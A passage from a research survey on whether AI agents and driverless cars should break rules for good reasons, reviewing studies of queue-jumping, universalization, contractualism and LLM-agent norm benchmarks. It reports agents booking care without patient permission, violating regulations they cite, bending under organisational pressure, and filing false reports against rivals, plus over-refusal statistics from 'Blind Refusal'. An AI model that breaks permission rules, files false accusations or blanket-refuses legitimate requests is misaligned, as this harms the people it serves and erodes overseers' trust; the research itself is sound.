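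Error is a stronger argument, because emergencies are rare. Suppose both cars at the junction run the same program, and an ambulance needs them to cross at one red light in 10,000. The program never misses a real ambulance, but at one in 1,000 of the other lights it detects one that isn't there. It will then cross wrongly about ten times for every time it crosses rightly. On the earlier numbers, a right crossing is worth 6 and a wrong one costs the two drivers 4 in total, so the program does worse than one that never crosses:

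6 − (10 × 4) = −34

To do better than strict compliance, a program would need fewer than 1.5 false alarms per 10,000 lights, so being right 99.9% of the time is not good enough.

The possibility of abuse strengthens the case. *The Law-Following AI Framework* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for.

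*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law has long expected human agents to obey it independently of their employers, so that employers cannot profit by pushing harm onto outsiders. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that sanctions may not deter AI agents, whose motives could differ greatly from ours, but that an agent which accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct would comply without sanctions.

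Experiments with language models suggest that employers could persuade an agent not to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), most models complied every time when a regulation used the word "requires" and they had no other incentives. Mentioning the penalty substantially reduced compliance in every model tested, perhaps because a stated fine looks like a price. Pressure from within the organisation could make compliant agents break the rule or non-compliant agents follow it. An agent with permission to make exceptions would be more susceptible to such pressure.

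Strict compliance has drawbacks too. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 configurations of language models to help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They helped least often with justified exceptions (22.7% of the time), the group closest to Anna's case. In many refusals, the models discussed the reasons against the rule but still declined to help.

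More permissive models did not necessarily judge better. Grok-4 helped in 58% of these cases, but also in 33.5% of cases where the rule was fair and deserved compliance. Helping a user break a rule is different from breaking one oneself, but the results show that distinguishing poorly between rules can lead to either a low or a high rate of violations.

Lawmakers can write exceptions that make strict compliance less harmful. A car that always obeyed the law would make way for the ambulance if the law required it to. Such exceptions work for ambulances at red lights, which are easy to foresee, but less well for emergencies nobody has thought of.

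A designer can also leave the decision to a person. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) describe a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital until its passenger forces it to. They would let users override a refusal based on the law if the users understand the violation and accept liability for it. They would not allow an override that endangers other people, so a passenger at the junction could send the car over the line only if this did not endanger the crossing traffic. If the taxi is empty, its remote operators could decide instead, but in Austin the emergency crews spent several minutes waving at the cars before they reached an operator.

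## How do people judge when a rule may be broken?

A passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal turn has to judge whether the emergency justifies it. People make smaller judgments of this kind every day, and psychologists have studied them mostly by asking people about queues. Everybody knows the rule of a queue, and most people can also recognise unwritten exceptions to it.

### Twenty-five reasons to skip the queue

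Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue in one of three settings: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In each scenario, somebody had a different reason for going straight to the front, and participants said whether that was OK. These are some of the results:

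| Setting | Reason for going to the front | Said it was OK |
|---|---|---|
| **Deli** | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| **Deli** | Dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| **Deli** | Wants more tap water | 56% |
| **Deli** | Is very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| **Deli** | Has questions about a catering order for next week | 31% |
| **Deli** | Wants a sandwich | 21% |
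| **Bathroom** | Is about to vomit | 86% |
| **Bathroom** | Only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
| **Airport** | Has a flight in 20 minutes | 59% |
| **Airport** | Has a flight in three hours | 19% |

(The percentages come from an appendix whose fractions imply about 400 respondents, so they probably include people who failed the attention check.)

No simple rule fits these answers. If people allowed no exceptions, every figure would be close to zero. Letting someone go ahead unless they want the main thing the queue is for (at the deli, buying food) fits slightly better, but it still gets some cases wrong. Nearly everyone lets the diabetic customer through even though he wants to buy something, and most people make the customer with catering questions wait even though that customer isn't buying anything yet.

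Participants also rated, from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off the queue-jumping would leave the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and the whole queue combined. They then said how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Finally, they rated how likely the scenario was to happen on any given day.

To find out which ratings mattered, Awad and colleagues divided the ratings for each scenario into quarters and compared the answers of the people in each quarter. For the "if everyone did it" question, the lowest and highest quarters gave significantly different answers in 18 of the 25 scenarios. The same was true in 18 or 19 scenarios for each of the ratings for the people waiting, in 15 for likelihood, and in only 3 for the queue-jumper's own benefit. These counts are a rough guide, because the researchers compared groups of different people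 using a statistical test designed for paired measurements. Across all the answers, "if everyone did it" had the strongest correlation with acceptability.

Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally thought about the burden on others and ignored the benefit to the queue-jumper. That goes too far, because the conclusion rests on comparing people who judged the same scenario. Between scenarios, need seems to matter a great deal. The diabetic customer got four times as much support as the one who wanted a sandwich, though both might hold up the queue for just as long.

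### A network with room for the situation

To put such judgments into a program, Awad and colleagues adapt the conditional preference network (CP-net), a diagram of what someone prefers under which conditions. A typical entry is "if we are eating meat, I prefer red wine to white".

Their example is a man called John, who is waiting in a queue when someone asks to go ahead of him. The diagram has one box for the place (the airport or elsewhere) and one for the time (John is on schedule or late). Arrows run from both boxes to a third, which holds his decision and a small table:

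- At the airport, he refuses, whether he is late or not.
- Elsewhere, he agrees if he is on schedule.
- Elsewhere, he refuses if he is late.

In an ordinary CP-net, every box stands for something the person has preferences about. It has no box for facts John doesn't choose, such as whether he is at an airport, or for his estimate of how much a delay would hurt the people behind him. Awad and colleagues therefore define the SEP-net, which has separate boxes for the scenario, the person's evaluations and their preferences.

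Anna's network would have scenario boxes for the red light and the ambulance, evaluation boxes for what the patient would gain and what would happen if every driver did the same, and a preference box for her judgment about crossing. She fills in the scenario, makes her estimates and looks up the answer in the table. A direct arrow from the red light to the judgment represents applying the rule without further thought, and the route through the estimates represents deliberation.

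In a short summary of the same project, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the better of two SEP-net versions predicted individual answers correctly 78.7% of the time. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did equally well but took five times as long to train. Based on the figures in the earlier appendix, guessing the majority's answer to each scenario would be right about 72% of the time, so the better SEP-net improves on that by about seven percentage points.

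The program fills in the preference table with the most common answer in its data, so the majority of participants determine the priority that input/output logic takes as given.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

The question about everyone jumping the queue is an example of universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Without the words "felt free", this test would rule out becoming a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. But everyone is already free to become a dentist, and most people don't want to.

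Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this idea into a model. Let U(*n*) be the total welfare if *n* people do the act, and let *i* be the number of interested people, who would do it if they thought it was morally all right. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

1 / (1 + *e*ˣ), where *x* = τ × (U(0) − U(*i*)) + β

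The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when there is no difference.

In the main experiment, participants read about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One of the 20, also called John, wants to use the hook. In the first version, nobody else is interested. In the second, the other 19 would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

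In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so using it gets him more fish and leaves nobody worse off. But 76% of participants found this acceptable when nobody else was interested in using the hook, and only 44% did when everyone was. Someone who adds up the outcomes of that one act should approve in both cases.

Participants may have taken the neighbours' restraint as a sign of a norm against the hook. A second experiment tested this by changing the danger while keeping the neighbours' behaviour the same. In both conditions, all the neighbours were interested in the hook but stuck to traditional fishing on principle. When the hooks could never harm the fish population, 93% of participants approved of John using one, compared with 51% when more than five hooks would destroy it. A norm inferred from the neighbours' behaviour cannot explain that difference.

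In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wouldn't suffer if the fish died out. Participants were still less likely to approve when many others were interested (42% compared with 71%), which suggests they considered everyone who used the lake. Someone who thinks this way about the junction would also consider the patient.

But not everyone reasons this way. When each participant saw six versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% always approved and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply where the number of interested people became dangerous.

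### Crossing to save time and crossing for an ambulance

The two methods can disagree about Anna. Suppose that ten drivers a night would like to jump the same red light on a quiet road, and that each would save time worth 1. If only Anna does it, she gains 1 and harms nobody. If all ten felt free to do it, drivers with a green light could no longer rely on it. If the resulting crashes did harm worth 16 in total, the overall result would be 10 − 16 = −6.

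In the ambulance case, we assume both drivers care enough about the patient to move if they feel free to. Universalization then compares both moving, worth 6, with neither moving, worth 0.

| | Change in total welfare from Anna's act alone | Change if everyone felt free to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossing to save time** | +1 | −6 |
| **Crossing for the ambulance when Ben moves** | +8 | +6 |
| **Crossing for the ambulance when Ben stays** | −2 | +6 |

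With τ at 0.5 and β at 0, the universalization model gives a 95% chance that someone approves of crossing for the ambulance and a 5% chance that they approve of crossing to save time. If the same formula used the +1 from Anna's act alone, the chance that they approve of crossing to save time would be 62%. Universalization therefore distinguishes the convenient violation from the justified one, although someone still has to measure the patient's gain and the drivers' losses on the same scale.

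It also counts Anna's crossing as acceptable when Ben stays put. This would suit a judge deciding afterwards whether to excuse her, but it is a poor guide for Anna, who still has to predict what Ben will do.

The verdict also depends on what the drivers want. If Ben cares only about himself, he won't move even if he feels free to. Anna is then the only interested driver, the total is −2, and the model no longer supports crossing. If every driver felt *obliged* to make way, the total would be 6 again, but the model covers only what people feel free to do.

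Universalizing an act also requires choosing which rule the act stands for. Levine and colleagues point out that John's act could stand for "everybody may use the hook" or "everybody named John may use the hook". In Anna's case, "drivers may cross to let an ambulance through" has good results, but "drivers may cross when they have an urgent reason" may not, since many people who are late for work would consider their reason urgent.

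### Both methods at once

In the fishing experiments, no existing rule forbade the hook. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people also universalize when they judge a breach of an established rule. Participants watched 39 clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water. In each clip, one character leaves the queue and goes straight to the water. A program calculated how this affected the others and simulated what would happen if all eight did the same.

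In one clip, someone jumps the queue for the only well, which lies at the end of a narrow path. This slightly delays some of the others but improves the group's total result. Participants still judged it wrong. The path would have jammed if everyone had tried it.

Across all the clips, the predictions of a model that used both the actual effects and universalization correlated at 0.89 with the average moral judgment. Without universalization, the correlation was 0.84. Universalization helped predict judgments for 64% of participants, and the effect on total welfare helped for 51%. Many people therefore seem to use both methods. No participant condemned every case of leaving the queue.

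### Imagining an agreement

Asking "what if everyone felt free to do that?" is close to asking what everyone would agree to. Contractualist moral theories derive right and wrong from such agreements. People seldom have time to actually negotiate, so *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they approximate the results of negotiation with quicker methods.

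*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends the same approach for AI systems. A system could apply a known rule, universalize, or simulate the bargain that the affected people would strike. It should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort of using it. The system would therefore follow the rule in ordinary traffic, but work out what the rule is for in an unusual case with a lot at stake. For example, a sign may say "emergency vehicles only", but drivers could reasonably agree to let in a doctor in an ordinary car and keep out an ambulance driver who is visiting a friend.

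To measure the benefit of an agreement, the paper suggests multiplying together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. This is called the Nash product. At the junction it gives

10 × (−2) × (−2) = 40

The result is positive only because the two drivers' losses are both negative and multiply to a positive number. The product makes sense only for agreements that leave everybody better off, and the drivers would not agree to this one. They would agree if they bargained before knowing who would be the patient. Each person would then expect to gain 2, as calculated earlier, and the product would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The contractualist argument for crossing therefore depends on when the imagined bargain takes place.

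The paper also tests four language models on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file whose owner it can't reach. Breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone in half of the stories, while in the rest it does more harm and benefits only the one who breaks it. Models instructed to apply rules did badly on the first half. Models that simulated a bargain got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Letting the models choose between the two methods gave intermediate accuracy and length.

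The bargaining instructions told the models to maximize mutual benefit and treat the result as the moral answer, and the researchers defined the correct answer as the one that produces mutual benefit. The high score for bargaining therefore shows only that models can carry out the method. Somebody with a different moral view might reject many of the "correct" answers.

Other researchers have questioned the theory as an account of human judgment. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that it cannot easily explain people's moral judgments about animals or future generations, neither of which can take part in a bargain. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for*, say that other moral theories could be combined with limits on time and computing power in the same way. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*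 (2026) adds that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which method a person uses.

### From approval to justification

Surveys can show which reasons for a violation a group accepts, but an impartial judge might disagree with the group. Awad and colleagues describe their work as a study of what people *think* is right or wrong. A program that learned from the majority could, like EMIL-A, pick up a harmful norm if most people supported it.

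The samples are narrow, even as evidence of what people accept. All but two participants in the water game study had grown up in the United States. The main fishing experiment started with 1,000 people and excluded 394 for failing control questions. Some of these questions checked whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook, so the fishing results describe people who accepted an unusual premise.

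The situations are also narrow. Most of the queue scenarios involve a short wait, and the people who lose out are standing there and could object. At the junction, a patient's life is at stake, and the drivers who have a green light don't know that Anna is about to cross. Participants also had time to think and knew all the relevant facts, while Anna has a few seconds and doesn't know whether Ben has heard the siren. Singh and Singh preferred court cases to surveys for similar reasons. Researchers could partly address these limits by describing the junction to British and German drivers, with and without a clue about what Ben will do, and asking whether Anna may cross.

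## How well do language-model agents handle norms without a formal framework?

Most people agree that a diabetic customer may skip the queue, although nobody has written that exception down. Large language models learn from text in which people describe such situations, complain about rule-breakers and defend exceptions. A model might therefore infer that getting an ambulance through matters more than obeying a stop line, without anyone encoding the rule, the exception or the priority between them.

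Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, propose building multi-agent systems that use language models to reason about norms. They argue that traditional normative agents rely on brittle symbolic reasoning and often have to know every norm in advance, which is unrealistic in societies whose norms change. A language model could instead discover a society's norms, identify those that currently apply, and choose an action that complies with them.

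In their example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three, who asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie has some general norms but none about scissors. It describes the request to a language model, which identifies two norms that fetching the scissors would violate. Rosie asks for an alternative that still satisfies the child, and the model suggests getting the mother's consent and bringing safety scissors. Rosie then stores the specific norms it has learned so that it doesn't need to consult the model next time.

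This idea is attractive because most of the formalisms covered so far start only after somebody has listed the relevant facts, norms and options. But Savarimuthu and colleagues present a vision, without experiments. Rosie can also satisfy the child without breaking any norm, an option Anna doesn't have.

### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

Models do well when asked directly about a familiar norm. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on five norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. They gave each model 30 short stories and 30 comic strips of the same stories, and asked eight questions about each, including what the norm was and whether anybody broke it. The models averaged 95% correct for text and 84% for comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%.

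The hardest stories involved a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. In these stories, a bystander scolds both the person who broke the norm and the people who tolerated the violation. Median accuracy on these stories was 75%, compared with about 96% on stories about ordinary violations.

The norm is less obvious in *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026). Somebody in a kitchen asks for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are nearby. The speaker probably means the clean one if people are serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up. Twelve models had to choose the right object in 9,000 such scenes. GPT-4.1, the best of them, was right 57% of the time from a description alone. Adding a formal-logic description of the scene raised this only to 60%, but adding a list of the norms to the prompt raised it to 99.6%.

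Some of the models' mistakes may have been reasonable interpretations. Abrams and colleagues generated the scenes from 51 that they had tested on people, who could select more than one object. Depending on the norm, people selected only the expected object in 31% to 65% of their answers.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow an unstated norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned actions in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, that a plan could reach with or without following the relevant norm, such as using the crosswalk. The plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. Compliance rose when the prompt mentioned a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose again when it stated the specific rule.

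Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help to find out what the models were missing. A description of the relevant objects in the scene improved compliance more than general norms retrieved from a database of 150,000 entries. The main difficulty was therefore noticing what mattered in the scene. Similarly, a driverless car could store the rule about ambulances and still fail to connect it with the flashing lights behind it.

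Language-model agents sometimes break a rule even after reading it. The agents in *BABA-Bench* (2026) carry out long tasks on behalf of patients, and some booked care without the patient's permission. Of the runs in which an agent had read the relevant permission rule, 29% still included a breach. Among runs that achieved everything the task required, those with a breach took more steps than those without, so the agents were not simply taking shortcuts.

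Agents can also cite a rule and break it anyway. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a regulation required a purchasing agent to choose certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Twelve models produced over 6,000 violations, and in 96% of them the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. When the prompt added a small and unlikely fine to a firmly worded rule, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, but five models stayed at 100%. A designer who relies on a language model to handle norms without a formal framework therefore has to test that particular model.

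### Learning a norm nobody has stated

A model can recognise queues and littering from its training data, so two studies used arbitrary rules to test whether models can learn a norm that is new to them.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins two established agents who are debating difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response." The newcomer runs on a small model, so it gains a lot from hearing their reasoning. When it had only a record of the last ten debates, it mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used a version of Claude Sonnet.

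Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the community. They tried four designs. The simplest imitates messages the community accepts, and another compares accepted messages with rejected ones. The component helped considerably, but the size of the improvement depended on the type of rule and the model.

The newcomers also copied habits of individual established agents that nobody enforced, such as writing everything in lower case. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more of these habits it picked up. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

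Copying everything is a sensible precaution if it has no downside. Children do it too, but they copy less when it does have one. Wynn and colleagues tested whether the models would too by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers became much worse at both following the rule and answering the questions, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used for the editing component, both measures fell by more than half.

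Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested larger models on 50 hidden norms. A newcomer moves around a simulated place, such as a café, with six to ten agents in all. It has its own errands to run, and whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent. After 200 steps, the newcomer's final statement of the norm goes into a series of new episodes, where it succeeds only if it completes its errands without a single violation. These are the success rates in a familiar layout:

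| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Keep out of a marked zone | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| **Procedure** | Walk round in one direction | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| **Coordination** | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| **Allocation** | Take seats in a set order | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| **All** | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

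Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the errands, so the errands themselves were not the problem. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. The best human result for each norm averaged 88%, but this figure covers only 25 of the norms and leaves out weaker attempts.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties, less from penalties given to others, and almost nothing from seeing others act without penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves unpunished, but revised this belief only after a penalty for its own move. A Bayesian learner would have lowered the probability of that norm after each unpunished move, though the one described earlier had the advantage of starting with a list of possible norms.

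*NormGym* reports somewhat better results on copying than *Reading the Room*. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. But this test covered only norms that were easy for the model, and red crosses marked exactly which moves the community punished. The newcomer in the debates received only silence, which is closer to how people often show disapproval.

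Further training helped only a little. After practising on similar norms, a small model that had never succeeded reached a 13.7% success rate on new ones, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

These rules are arbitrary, so neither study includes a good reason to break one. An agent with a perfect score could still follow a rule when it should break it, such as by stopping at a red light while an ambulance waits behind it.

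### PAVE: four steps to a violation

PAVE, the traffic simulation by Yehia and colleagues, does test whether agents can break a rule for a good reason. Its name stands for perception, assessment, verdict and emulation, and a language model carries out each step. At the junction, with invented scores, the steps would look like this:

1. **Perception.** The model turns the scene into a structured record. It notes whether an authority is present and how far away, what others are doing, and any important cues, each with a distance and a severity from 1 to 100. Anna's record would include no police officer, a stationary Ben, and a siren close behind her with a severity of 90.
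2. **Assessment.** The model gives five scores from 1 to 100. Two of them represent Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. The others are the risk of getting caught, the benefit of breaking the rule, and legitimacy. To score legitimacy, the model asks whether obeying would cause real harm (necessity), whether the violation is as small as possible (proportionality), and whether a lawful action would achieve the same result (alternatives). Anna's crossing might score 80.
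3. **Verdict.** The agent compares legitimacy with a threshold. If Anna's threshold is 60, she may cross, and the other scores influence how she does it. If she were merely late for work, legitimacy might be 20. She would then have to stay, however much she stood to gain and however unlikely she was to get caught.
4. **Emulation.** The agent acts on the verdict and breaks only the rule that the emergency justifies breaking. Agents nearby see what it does and may take it into account.

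Yehia and colleagues tested PAVE in a simulated town with four models, running each scenario five times. In the first scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the way out leads through a red light. The second adds traffic officers who tell people to wait. In the third, pedestrians who are 15 minutes late for a meeting see others jaywalk. The researchers looked for four properties, with these results for GPT-4o:

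- **Legitimate violation:** before the fire, nobody broke the rule. During it, agents chose to break it at 81% of their opportunities. The late pedestrians copied the jaywalkers only 4% of the time.
- **Deference to authority:** agents obeyed the officers 94% of the time, even when they judged a violation legitimate.
- **Recovery:** agents went back to obeying the rules about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire.
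- **Bounded scope:** during the fire, agents broke unrelated rules only 2% of the time. For example, they left an unattended bike alone.

The other models showed the same pattern, though GPT-4o-mini was weaker. Thirty people rated how plausible the behaviour looked in excerpts from the GPT-4o runs, giving PAVE an average of 5.8 out of 7 and an ordinary agent 3.4. They did not rate whether the behaviour was justified.

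Yehia and colleagues then removed the threshold while keeping the scores. They also ran the scenarios with a standard "generative agent", an earlier design that has a memory and makes plans but has none of PAVE's modules:

| GPT-4o agents | Full PAVE | No threshold | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied jaywalkers when late** | 4% | 39% | 58% |
| **Broke unrelated rules in the fire** | 2% | 21% | 31% |
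| **Obeyed officers** | 94% | 78% | 16% |

The standard agent also broke the red-light rule at only 12% of its opportunities during the fire, because it rated the fire about as important as the red light. Its rating prompt gave high scores to events such as a break-up or a college acceptance, so this comparison mainly exposes a flaw in the older design. Removing the threshold is a fairer test of PAVE's structure. Without the threshold, the same model with the same five scores copied the jaywalkers about ten times as often.

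PAVE therefore supports one part of the proposal by Savarimuthu and colleagues and undercuts another. Nobody had to write an exception to the red-light rule for fires, because the model could infer from the scene why the fire mattered. But the researchers still wrote the basic rules, the three questions about legitimacy and the requirement to pass the threshold by hand. Even GPT-4o-mini with PAVE outperformed GPT-4o as a standard agent on all four properties, so at least for these models, adding PAVE's structure helped more than using a stronger model.

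The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because it is an instruction in the prompt that the model may not follow, and the same model produces the legitimacy score. More cautious agents are given a higher threshold. That is reasonable for simulating a varied population, but whether Anna's crossing is justified should not depend on how bold she is.

Anna needs to consider the welfare of the group, whereas the agents in the fire broke the rule to save themselves, and none of PAVE's five scores measures group welfare. The scores also don't measure whether her crossing will help, which depends on Ben. If he stood still, that would count only as evidence that other people obey the stop line. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test violations that require coordination between several agents, conflicts between authorities, or emergencies whose seriousness is disputed.

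Deferring to authority would have helped the driverless cars in Austin, which failed to respond to officers waving at them. But in the café scenario, an agent also counts as successful if it waits near a fire because an officer told it to, even if the officer is wrong.

### Sharing a lake

Experiments with shared resources test whether agents look after the group. The best known is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

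Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Most models never managed it. When a selfish newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%.

The groups lasted longer when the prompt encouraged universalization. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of that prompt, which included the amount above which the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Piatti and colleagues thought that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions, and the prompt already contained some of that information. The improvement therefore does not show that the models would universalize on their own.

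Better reasoning in later models has not by itself solved the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. In one study that Yehia and colleagues describe, agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. Models trained for reasoning tended to choose the one without punishment and exploit it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other and cooperated.

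Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make their own laws. Five agents again share a lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round to survive. They write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote, and the laws that pass take effect automatically. Eight models each played five runs of every version. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

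| Supply of fish | No laws | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty for all five** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Just enough** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Too little** | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row may be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the last row, the lake ends up yielding 28 units a round, enough for only four agents. The agents often proposed laws to exile a member, but then voted them down.

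Whether such a law passed depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. When a preview named the agent the law would remove, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the same law would remove somebody only in a later round and the preview therefore showed no effects. Adding one sentence could also raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Swings this large make it hard to conclude that these models follow any stable rule for weighing one member's loss against the group's gain.

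Voting against exile is not clearly a mistake, either. Rehm counts a group as successful if nobody starves, so a group that exiles one member and feeds the other four counts the same as one that feeds all five. This measure leaves out the exiled agent's loss, much as the first payoff table for the junction left out the patient. When the group started with a reserve of 100 units, the success rate rose to 27.5%, and nearly all the successful groups kept every member. Turning on the models' extended reasoning also raised the rate to 27.5%, but all the successful groups had removed somebody.

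### Reports and bans

A group can also protect a shared good by punishing those who damage it. In experiments where people contribute to a common fund, letting them pay to punish low contributors raises contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option slightly lowered contributions among language-model agents, partly because the more generous agents received more punishment.

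In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied reports and bans in three settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each group were well behaved. The others either were told to win at all costs or ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. Any agent could report another for breaking the norms, and at first every reported agent was removed.

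The badly behaved agents broke more norms and also filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, when these agents ran on the specially trained model, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same model's reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the accurate reports were also self-interested, since overfishing hurts everyone who uses the lake, including the agent that reports it.

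Checking each report with a small language model helped, but false reporters could simply try again. Removing anyone who filed a false report also punished honest mistakes. The most reliable system gave each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how heavily false reports are penalized. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and with *k* at 3, one false report halves it to 1/3. Each further false report counts more than the last, so an agent with ten true and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07. If true and false reports counted equally, it would have 0.52 and could keep accusing its rivals. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad agent.

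Reputation helps with the earlier problem of agents that abuse an institution's trust. But the checker tests only whether an agent broke a norm, and the system cannot excuse a justified violation. If Ben accurately reported Anna for crossing the line, the system would remove her from the road.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

Several of these tests used models that were already old. Yehia and colleagues published in 2026 but used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and Chowdhury and colleagues used models of about the same age, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026. *NormAct* and *NormGym* tested much newer models, but developers have since released stronger ones that neither includes.

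Language models have had trouble inferring norms for several generations. GPT-4.1 and the much later GPT-5.6 Sol both did far better when they were told the norms than when they had to infer them. Their tasks were too different to show whether the gap is shrinking, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in *NormGym* suggests that better models can narrow it.

There is less evidence about justified violations. *NormAct* and *NormGym* both count every departure from the norm as a failure. They therefore cannot show whether a newer model would cross the line for an ambulance but not just because it was late, or whether it would still need PAVE's threshold to distinguish the two cases.

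## What have attempts to combine these formalisms achieved?

PAVE added a written procedure to a language model. Other researchers have combined formal methods with each other, usually because one lacks something another has. For example, deontic logic can state the stop-line rule but does not account for the patient's payoff of 10, which appears in the payoff tables without the rule.

### From a written rule to a game

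The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Her framework for analysing institutions describes any interaction as an "action situation", in which participants' actions jointly produce outcomes. The physical surroundings, the members' attributes and the rules shape the situation, but in the short term people can change only the rules.

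Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023), in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, turned this framework into software. The user describes a situation in a logical language, and a program converts the description into an extensive-form game, which is a game laid out as a tree of moves. The language has four types of rule:

- **Boundary rules** determine who takes part.
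- **Position rules** give the participants roles.
- **Choice rules** give each role its available actions.
- **Control rules** specify what each combination of actions leads to, and with what probability.

Every rule also has a priority number. Default rules have priority 0, and a rule with a higher number overrides one with a lower number. The ban on crossing at the junction could look like this:

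`rule(junction, choice, 1, if role(D,driver) then ~can(D,cross) where [light(red)]).`

In words, a driver at a red light cannot cross, and this overrides any rule of priority 0 that lets drivers cross. Without the ban, the program would build the game as follows:

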